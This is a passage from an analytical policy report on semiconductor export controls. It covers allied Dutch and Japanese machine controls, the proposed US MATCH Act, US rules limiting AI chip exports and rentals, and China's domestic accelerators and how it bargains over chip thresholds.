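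Japan named no target country, and its trade ministry said the controls were not aimed at anyone. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but shipments to 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, qualify for a simpler bulk licence. China is not among them, so exporters have to apply for each sale there, which has much the same effect as a rule against China.

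In 2024 Japan added scanning electron microscopes for examining chips and technology for the newest type of transistor to its export controls. That December, the United States again extended its legal reach over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, among others. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced further controls in January 2025. The three governments had presumably discussed the sequence beforehand. An ally whose controls were close enough to the American ones could keep its companies out of the American licensing system.

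### Chinese countermeasures

On 3 July 2023, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. It supplied most of the world's output of both. Chinese officials said the measure targeted no particular country, as the Dutch and Japanese had said of their own controls. The announcement came three days after the Dutch order appeared and less than three weeks before Japan's took effect. This timing suggested that China was responding to those controls, although the United States had also given it many reasons to retaliate.

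China has since created a legal means of retaliating against companies that comply with foreign export controls. *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the current Dutch trade minister's answer to parliament, describes a Chinese decree on foreign laws that apply outside their own territory. The decree allows China to take countermeasures, which may also apply outside its territory, and to list foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws.

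A company that stopped servicing Chinese machines because an American law required it could presumably end up on that list. It is less clear whether China would treat a refusal by the Dutch government the same way. If it would not, allied governments have another reason to adopt controls in their own name, even when the United States decides what those controls contain. Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about China's response.

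### The MATCH Act

Some members of the US Congress think the allied controls still leave too many gaps. The bipartisan *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), usually called the MATCH Act, was introduced in April 2026. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was making verifiable progress. If an ally missed the deadline, the US government would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment, either directly or by restricting the American components inside it.

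The bill as introduced goes much further than the October 2023 rule. It covers all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay", so the argument over 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres would no longer matter. It requires a policy of refusal for the whole of China, except for existing foreign-owned factories. It would also cover foreign machines with any controlled American content or with chips that American technology helped to make, and nearly every modern machine contains such chips. Machines that Chinese customers have already bought would lose most of their servicing if they were in advanced factories or belonged to certain Chinese companies.

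Under the bill, an ally could end the American controls by adopting equivalent ones, and the United States would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its rules. This would in effect turn what happened to the NXT:1980i into a standing procedure, but the ally would have much less discretion because licences would have to follow a policy of denial.

Another provision would cover machines that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This test applies as of the date the bill becomes law, so a later improvement in Chinese machines would not by itself free foreign ones from the controls. By contrast, the computer limits of the 1990s rose partly because officials thought buyers could get similar computers elsewhere.

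CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets, and reports that the sponsors want to stop China from buying from non-American suppliers at the expense of American ones. The provision on immersion scanners would cost American firms almost nothing directly because they do not make these machines. Other provisions cover etching and deposition tools that American firms do sell, but those firms already face strict controls at home and would benefit if foreign competitors faced the same ones.

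The bill's sponsor offered a replacement text in committee on 22 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill that day, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate has a separate version, so the details could still change.

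The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since the spring. Sjoerdsma raised it with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress in June (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

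ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), down from roughly a third in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The company could probably survive the loss, since demand from AI brought it record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that restrictions would only make Chinese firms develop their own machines faster, which may be right even though ASML has an obvious interest in saying so.

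Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Germany has its own stake because two German companies supply ASML, Zeiss with optics and Trumpf with lasers. The EU's trade commissioner told reporters after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

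China has encouraged the dispute. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reported approvingly that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the bill "extremely unwise". Days earlier, the Dutch foreign minister had said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions.

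Supporters of the MATCH Act hoped to attach it to the annual US defence bill, which Congress expected to take up in December 2026. On 4 December, Dutch Prime Minister Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The act had not yet become law.

### Shared concern or American reach

The Netherlands and Japan may have moved towards the American position because they shared the American worry about China's military, or because they knew the United States could restrict their companies' exports through its control over American components and technology.

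In May 2026, the Dutch minister said in answers to parliamentary questions that the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*). He described the Dutch approach as "surgical" and added that export control was not an export ban.

The timing of the Dutch controls gives this explanation some support. The Netherlands stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019 and published its first national list in June 2023, months before the United States claimed authority over scanners with any American part. But the United States had also lobbied for the EUV decision, and in October 2022 it had extended its legal reach over other foreign products, so its allies could anticipate further extensions. The timing therefore does not show that the Dutch government would have acted without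 pressure.

The content of the first list is better evidence. If American reach had been all that mattered, the Dutch would probably have adopted a limit that satisfied Washington in the first place. Their limit did not satisfy Washington, but it still meant that up to about 20 transactions a year would need licences that could be refused. This suggests that the Dutch government had a real but narrower concern, or wanted to do just enough. Japan's list is harder to interpret because its broad coverage fits either a shared concern or a detailed American request.

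The reach of American export controls explains the September 2024 change much better. The Netherlands adopted the same upper and lower overlay limits as the United States, and doing so returned licensing to Dutch officials. The match could be a coincidence, but that is unlikely.

The fight over the MATCH Act suggests that neither a shared view of the danger nor American pressure fully explains the allies' controls. Congress would have little reason to threaten allies who fully shared the American view. The bill would spare any country that matched the American controls, so if the allies responded only to threats, the Dutch might have offered to tighten their rules by now. They have so far lobbied against the bill instead, perhaps because it may still fail and because compliance would cost ASML much more than the 2024 change did.

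Shared concern most likely led the Netherlands and Japan to control their most advanced machines, and the reach of US export rules probably led the Dutch to restrict more than they would have on their own. Commercial interests and fear of China probably shaped details such as the 2023 exemption for older scanners and the refusal to name a target country.

The United States could probably use the same method to make allied equipment makers comply with a chip treaty, for instance by requiring them to stop supplying a state that broke it. It could not force China to accept a particular threshold this way, because the method depends on American parts inside another country's product, and Huawei's newer accelerators rely increasingly on Chinese factories and memory.

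## US chip limits for states without an accelerator industry

The Netherlands and Japan could bargain over their controls because they make machines that China cannot easily get elsewhere. Most states have no comparable product to withhold, and the United States has twice set limits on how they may buy or rent American accelerators. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have rationed AI chips across most of the world, but a new administration dropped it before its main requirements took effect. A narrower rule of November 2026 requires licences for exports to five countries and limits how much computing power data centres anywhere can rent to Chinese companies.

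### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the rule in its last week in office. It kept the threshold of 4,800 TPP for a single chip and added limits on the total performance that a country or a buyer could import. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and the developer of a closed model keeps them private.

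The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | What they could import |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Middle | About 120, including India, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Poland and Switzerland | A fixed total per country, with exceptions |
| Bottom | China, Russia and about twenty others | Almost nothing |

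Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s, which people usually rounded to 50,000. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. One country's three-year allowance was about 0.33% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in the world by January 2026.

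Small orders did not count towards the cap. A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a licence. The buyer still had to send BIS a certification and report when it reached the yearly maximum, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice.

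There were also ways to exceed the cap. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. A vetted company from the middle tier could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. Vetted companies from the top tier could put up to 7% of their computing in any one middle-tier country if they kept at least 75% in the top tier.

Under that last allowance, an American company with 3 million H100-equivalents could have put 210,000 of them in Malaysia, more than four times Malaysia's own cap. The cap therefore mainly restricted middle-tier governments and local companies that had not gone through American vetting.

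### Objections and repeal

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. A German company could buy chips freely for a site in Frankfurt but faced limits in Poland, although both countries belong to the EU's single market. The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland also complained.

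The cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents threatened India's future plans more than its existing data centres. By late 2025 India's public AI programme alone had lined up about 38,000 accelerators of various kinds, so the cap would have left little for large private projects without special approval. Few other middle-tier countries are likely to have been near the cap when the rule appeared, so much of the anger was probably about being placed in the middle tier, or about what these countries hoped to build later.

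The American sellers Nvidia and Oracle also criticized the rule, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that middle-tier countries would turn to China for their AI infrastructure.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Morrison Foerster links the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS's stated reasons were the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". A national cap is the closest thing so far to the country quotas a treaty might contain, and the reaction to it supports the earlier suspicion that states find quotas hard to accept because quotas rank them openly. It is difficult to say how much the importers' protests mattered, though, because Nvidia wanted the same outcome and the new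 administration had little attachment to its predecessor's rule.

For the next eighteen months the rule remained law but no one enforced it, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions. It kept worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

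### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the US commerce secretary had determined that the five present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed licences for such chips since 2023.

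Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller meets reporting duties. A Brazilian company building a data centre in Brazil may therefore need American permission when an American competitor there does not. Queiroz (2026) makes this complaint in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, an article for a Brazilian technology site, and adds that the exemption requires monthly reports on the chips, their performance and their recipients.

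The new rule leaves most of the Diffusion Rule's middle tier alone, but it is in some ways harder than the Diffusion Rule on the five countries it names. They have no published cap, but they also have no published allowance within which officials would normally approve requests. A government planning a large data centre might prefer a small published allowance to having none.

The rule's other main part is an aggregate threshold of 12 million TPP for computing rented to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that they know will exceed this threshold.

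The threshold equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840), 222 B300s or 86 Rubins. Nvidia sells Rubins in racks of 72, so one rack is below the limit and two exceed it.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a shipment (2025 rule) | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Computing rented to Chinese and similar companies (2026 rule) | 12 million | 758 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year (2025 rule) | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
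| Middle-tier country, 2025–2027 (2025 rule) | 790 million | 49,900 |

A per-chip threshold would have been a clumsy way to control rentals. Nearly every accelerator in a modern AI data centre is above 4,800 TPP, so exporters would have needed a licence even to rent a single chip to a Chinese retailer for customer service. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. Such training takes many chips at once, so an aggregate limit can restrict large customers without requiring licences for small ones.

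The limit caps the rate of computing, not the total amount. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A customer just below the limit could do that much work in about five months. The limit would slow a project of that size but not prevent it, and would be a much greater obstacle to the largest training runs.

Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to each data centre, or group of linked ones, rather than to each customer, so twenty small Chinese customers could together push an operator over it. A large customer might stay under it by renting from several operators with unconnected sites, although operators must also check who owns their customers and whether a seemingly independent customer is working for a Chinese company.

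The rule also applies to chips already in place. Data centres that were supplying more than the limit before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged, but an operator in Malaysia that hopes to buy Nvidia's next chip may not want to contest them in court.

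### How the five states responded

Malaysia has the most to lose, with nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Two days after the announcement, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government would pass the requirements on to all 117 approved projects. But Johari also said Malaysia had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants, and wanted names and shipping manifests before acting against anyone.

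On 1 December the minister asked Washington for a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that the authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of the customers.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation the same day. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). It would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. These conditions are separate from licences for imported accelerators, but Anwar presented the two issues as parts of one negotiation.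 Malaysia had "no other choice", he said, if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

Singapore was more concerned about its reputation. In a statement on the day of the announcement, the government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the US check how companies there use the chips, but pointed out that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, cites 2025 figures that help explain the calm tone. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Most of the rest went straight to other countries, and Wong thought Singapore could manage the loss of some of that trade.

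Singapore was put on the list even though it had let American officials inspect Megaspeed, a cloud company based there, in June 2025 and had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, that December. The United States is investigating Megaspeed over possible diversion of Nvidia chips, and the company denies wrongdoing. Singapore's home affairs ministry said that American investigators had given it little help despite repeated requests, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

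Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact. According to Queiroz, the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no specific evidence of diversion through Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the reason for the restriction is a data centre that developers are building for TikTok at the port of Pecém. Queiroz worries more about a public supercomputer, budgeted at about 1 billion reais, that may need thousands of accelerators and therefore American approval.

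*Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) lists the chip dispute with two other quarrels from the same week, over tariffs and over food exports to the Philippines. It is therefore hard to tell Brazil's reaction to the chip rule from its general irritation with Washington.

Thailand and Indonesia seem to have kept a lower profile. Thailand Business News' *Washington's New AI Chip Mandate Tests Thailand's Tech Ambitions* (2026) highlighted the compliance duties that cloud providers would face.

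### What importing states ask for

These states most often raise the issue of chip supply. Singapore wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has been discussing practical arrangements with the head of BIS. India has made similar requests in trade talks. In February 2025 it agreed with the United States to draw up a plan for large-scale American AI infrastructure in India, and a year later the two countries promised in a joint trade statement to increase trade in graphics processors. The United Arab Emirates negotiated for a steady supply of Nvidia's best chips and offered money and security guarantees in return.

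Equal treatment matters most to states that consider themselves friends of the United States or have companies of their own to protect. The EU's January 2025 complaint was about equal treatment, as is Brazil's objection to the exemption for American companies. Singapore's trade and digital ministries took care to mention that exemption in a statement reproduced in Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), but did not criticise it.

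Importers differ most over whether they should have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Anwar refuses to exclude Chinese investors. President Lula said in October 2026 that Brazil would develop its own AI to avoid depending on the United States or China, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. By contrast, the chief executive of the Emirati AI company G42 told the Financial Times in 2023 that it could not work with both sides, and the company removed Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

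States without an accelerator industry have mostly sought a voice in the rules through large international forums, though none of the proposals and agreements described here obliges anyone to sell chips. *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Lula's adviser Celso Amorim urged developing countries to respond to the race through the BRICS group. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters for training large models was in a developing country, and proposed a global fund that could help provide computing. The same year, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity, which called for a non-discriminatory business environment. The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026, which both the United States and China endorsed, referred to a voluntary charter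 on wider access to AI resources.

The five governments have talked about licences, evidence and the treatment of companies, and hardly at all about whether 4,800 or 12 million TPP is the right number. This supports, with some qualification, the prediction that importers bargain mainly over access. Malaysia is also defending its freedom to deal with China, which it would not necessarily give up for better access to Nvidia's chips. The numbers may still become contentious. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12-million limit and on how officials decide which data centres are linked.

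### What leverage they have

The Gulf states have used their money and energy to gain access to American chips. In May 2025, the week BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large as their own, and to align their security rules more closely with American ones. That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300-class chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. At the B300's 54,000 TPP, each approval was equivalent to about 119,000 H100s, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country over three years.

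The two governments received licences, though, rather than an exemption from licensing. The approvals came six months after the announcements and covered far fewer chips than the 500,000 a year that press reports had mentioned for the Emirates. Few other importers could make a comparable offer. Malaysia and Brazil want foreign investment in their own data centres and could hardly finance American ones.

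Good data-centre sites give host states less bargaining power than one might expect. American cloud companies want land and power abroad, and Anwar cited Google's $15 billion project in Malaysia as a reason to stay on good terms with American investors. But a half-finished data centre is useless without chips, so Washington can also threaten Malaysia's $100 billion of investment by withholding them. President Trump has further weakened the hosts' position by saying that American companies should not build data centres abroad and threatening to tax those that do, according to Galão.

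The obvious alternative is to buy Chinese chips. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the statement within about a day. BIS had warned companies the week before that using these chips could break American export rules. Supply is also limited because Huawei's output is a tiny fraction of Nvidia's and Chinese buyers want most of it.

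The threat to buy Chinese chips may be more effective at persuading American politicians than it would be if carried out, since Brad Smith's argument that the Diffusion Rule would drive countries towards China was one of the main arguments against it. The threat did not prevent the November rule, perhaps because officials by then worried more about Chinese companies using American chips in these countries than about the countries buying Chinese ones. The threat should become more credible if Huawei's exports grow.

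Importers have another source of leverage that they have barely used, which is their help in tracing chips after delivery. The United States can block a shipment on its own, but it needs Malaysia's help to find out where a chip went after reaching Johor. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips, and Singapore has let American inspectors in. Neither has received a firm promise of supply in return.

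A treaty would make importing states' help more valuable, because inspectors would have to visit data centres regularly and in many more countries. An importer could then ask for guaranteed access to chips in return for opening its sites, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access to civilian nuclear technology. But it would first have to know which chips those sites held, and Malaysia's request for a list of importers suggests that some hosts could not currently declare their covered chips accurately, whatever the threshold.

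## China, a lagging state building its own chips

China depends less each year on American permission to install accelerators, while Malaysia and Brazil still need it for almost every one. In 2026, the Chinese government held back hundreds of thousands of American chips that the United States was willing to sell. China is the only country besides the United States that both makes accelerators in large numbers and trains models close to the frontier, so a common threshold would achieve little without its consent.

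### Chinese accelerators in 2026

Huawei produces most of China's domestically made AI computing power. Its current chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the TPP of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh of the B300's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in total computing power is much larger, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, even assuming Huawei makes 2 million chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate of 1–2% of all American output.

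Memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind. The rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the US controls of December 2024 or got through smugglers, and the stockpile will probably run out this year. Chinese memory production is growing fast, but even in an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

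The chips themselves are also several years behind. On Huawei's own roadmap, the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 at 8 bits is the 970, due in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared. In September 2026 Huawei brought its next training chip forward by three quarters of a year, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). This chip, the Ascend 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, according to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), from the Russian publisher Открытые системы.

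A per-chip threshold of 4,800 or 6,000 TPP would cover every AI chip Huawei makes in 2026. A threshold of 10,000 would cover only the 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate, or 39% of the year's output by computing power, and a threshold of 15,000 would cover none of that output. Any of the four thresholds would cover nearly every data-centre chip that Nvidia now makes.

The lagging state in the earlier example wanted a threshold of 15,000 for this reason, but it would suit China less well. It would cover the imported H800s and H200s that Chinese companies own, which have a TPP of 15,840. If agreed today, it would also start to cover Huawei's newest chips within months, because the Ascend 960DT should have a TPP of about 16,000.

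### Linking weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Huawei says it can perform up to 300,000 trillion operations per second, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) supports the assumption that these are 16-bit operations. The nearest Nvidia equivalent is the GB300 NVL72, a single rack of 72 B300s.

CloudMatrix 384: 300,000 × 16 = 4.8 million TPP, or 303 H100-equivalents

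GB300 NVL72: 72 × 54,000 = 3.9 million TPP, or 245 H100-equivalents

The Huawei system scores 23% higher than the Nvidia rack, with more than five times as many chips. By commonly quoted figures, it uses about four times as much electricity. Nvidia's score depends on 4-bit arithmetic, while the Ascend chip works in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). At 16 bits, the Nvidia rack is a little over half as fast as the Huawei system.

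A per-chip threshold of 15,000 would therefore cover the Nvidia rack and exempt the more powerful Huawei system. An aggregate threshold would treat them much more alike. Under a limit of 12 million TPP, the number the United States uses for rented computing, an operator could run two Huawei systems or three Nvidia racks.

The difference between a per-chip threshold and a limit on a site's total computing power matters more as Chinese data centres grow. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). At 8,000 TPP each, 160,000 chips would total 1.28 billion TPP, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents. A per-chip threshold of 10,000 TPP would cover none of them, although the site's total would be more than 100 times a limit of 12 million TPP.

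Huawei's comparisons with Nvidia can make its systems look better than they are. Xu said that the Atlas 950, with up to 8,192 chips, would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system due in late 2026. But the Atlas fills 160 cabinets, compared with one for the Nvidia system. Seven of the Nvidia systems would together have a higher TPP than the Atlas, although chips in different systems would exchange data more slowly than chips in the same one.

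TPP also doesn't measure how much of a system's speed its users actually get. In the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei could not achieve this with the Atlas's 8,192 chips, so data travelling between distant parts of the system shares links that may be congested. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

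China could reasonably ask for its large systems to count for less under an aggregate threshold. The Wassenaar computer limit is a precedent, since it gives an ordinary processor a third of the weight of a vector processor. But China's allowance would have to shrink as Huawei's software improved, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when that had happened.

### The H20, the H200 and the January 2026 rule

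Nvidia regained permission to sell its H20 to China in the summer of 2025. Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip and pressed Chinese firms not to buy it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter ending that October.

Washington then offered a much better chip. President Trump said after a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The terms appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, provided that the chip met two limits:

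- a TPP below 21,000
- memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The second limit closes the gap that the H20 exposed in earlier rules, which ignored memory. The table applies both limits to American chips and, for comparison, to Chinese ones. The American figures are commonly quoted speeds, and those for the Ascend 960DT assume that Huawei doubles the 950DT's performance as planned.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits |
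|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (planned) | 16,000 | About 8,000 | No, because of bandwidth |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit of 21,000, and the rule lists it as an example of an eligible chip, so officials very likely chose that limit to let it through. This fits the prediction that a country will set its export threshold just above the products its firms want to sell.

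A treaty threshold of 21,000 TPP would be close to ideal for China. It would exempt every chip Huawei now makes and every chip Chinese companies can legally buy from the United States, while covering the B200s, B300s and Rubins in American data centres. Adding the limit on memory bandwidth would make the threshold worse for China from 2027, when the Ascend 960DT would exceed that limit.

The rule also limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and those shipments may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country. A treaty could require a similar test, though the parties would presumably want laboratories that neither side controls.

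Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By TPP, that stockpile equals about two thirds of Huawei's expected chip output this year.

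Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Why China turned chips away

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed a "paucity of orders" on China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Chinese technology companies wanted the H200, so the shortage seems to have come more from the government than from the buyers. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mostly to run them.

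Beijing may also have been bargaining. During the H20 dispute, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, suggested that China might be using its restrictions as leverage to get the B30A, a proposed chip with about half the power of a B300. The offer of the H200 was a fair test of this idea, because if China had only been holding out for something much better than the H20, it should have let the H200 in freely. Instead it let in a limited number, about 10,000 for each of several large internet companies. That looks more like rationing to protect Huawei's market, although China could still be holding out for a newer generation of chips.

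China probably wants a treaty threshold on its own chips to be as loose as possible, since exempting its Ascends does China no harm. Import limits are different, because a strict American limit protects Huawei from competition at home and spares the Chinese government from having to refuse its own companies permission to buy American chips. Beijing could therefore complain about a strict export threshold and still find it useful.

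Importing states might accept a treaty threshold they dislike in return for a reliable supply of accelerators, but this deal is less promising for China, which has just declined much of the supply on offer. China would probably value high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment more, because shortages of these limit what Huawei can build. They would also help China catch up, so the United States would be far more reluctant to offer them.

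China also objects to American limits on computing that its companies rent abroad. These positions are compatible if the government wants to decide for itself how much American computing Chinese companies use, and where. Renting is attractive because a company can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without adding to Nvidia's market share in China.

### How far behind China may be by 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, published *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) in December. The paper compares two paths for American policy. Each ratio below is the computing installed in the United States divided by all the computing available to Chinese firms.

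| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

Under strict enforcement, the United States would stop chip smuggling and unauthorised renting and would withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium Group estimates that this would widen the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, the gap would depend mainly on how many chips China makes. Under the other policy, Chinese companies would have more American computing, but they would rent it through large American cloud providers under American supervision. The firm thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

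These gaps are smaller than the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output, largely because Chinese firms also use American chips. A treaty that assigned chips to the country where they are located would not count computing that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia as Chinese. The gap in declared computing could therefore be larger than the one in Rhodium Group's ratios.

The uncertainty about 2030 makes it harder to agree on a deal now. If the two governments negotiated national quotas in 2027, with the United States having 12 times as much computing as China, China would have about 8% of their combined total. Its share would then fall below 6% if the gap grew to 17 times, or double to about 17% if the gap shrank to 5 times.

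A Chinese government that trusts its chipmakers would refuse a quota of 8%, because it expects a 16% share in three years. An American government that expects those chipmakers to disappoint would consider 8% generous. Both would rather wait, unless waiting would harm them in some other way. If both thought the chipmakers were equally likely to succeed or disappoint, each would expect a Chinese share of about 11%, and they would at least be bargaining around the same number.

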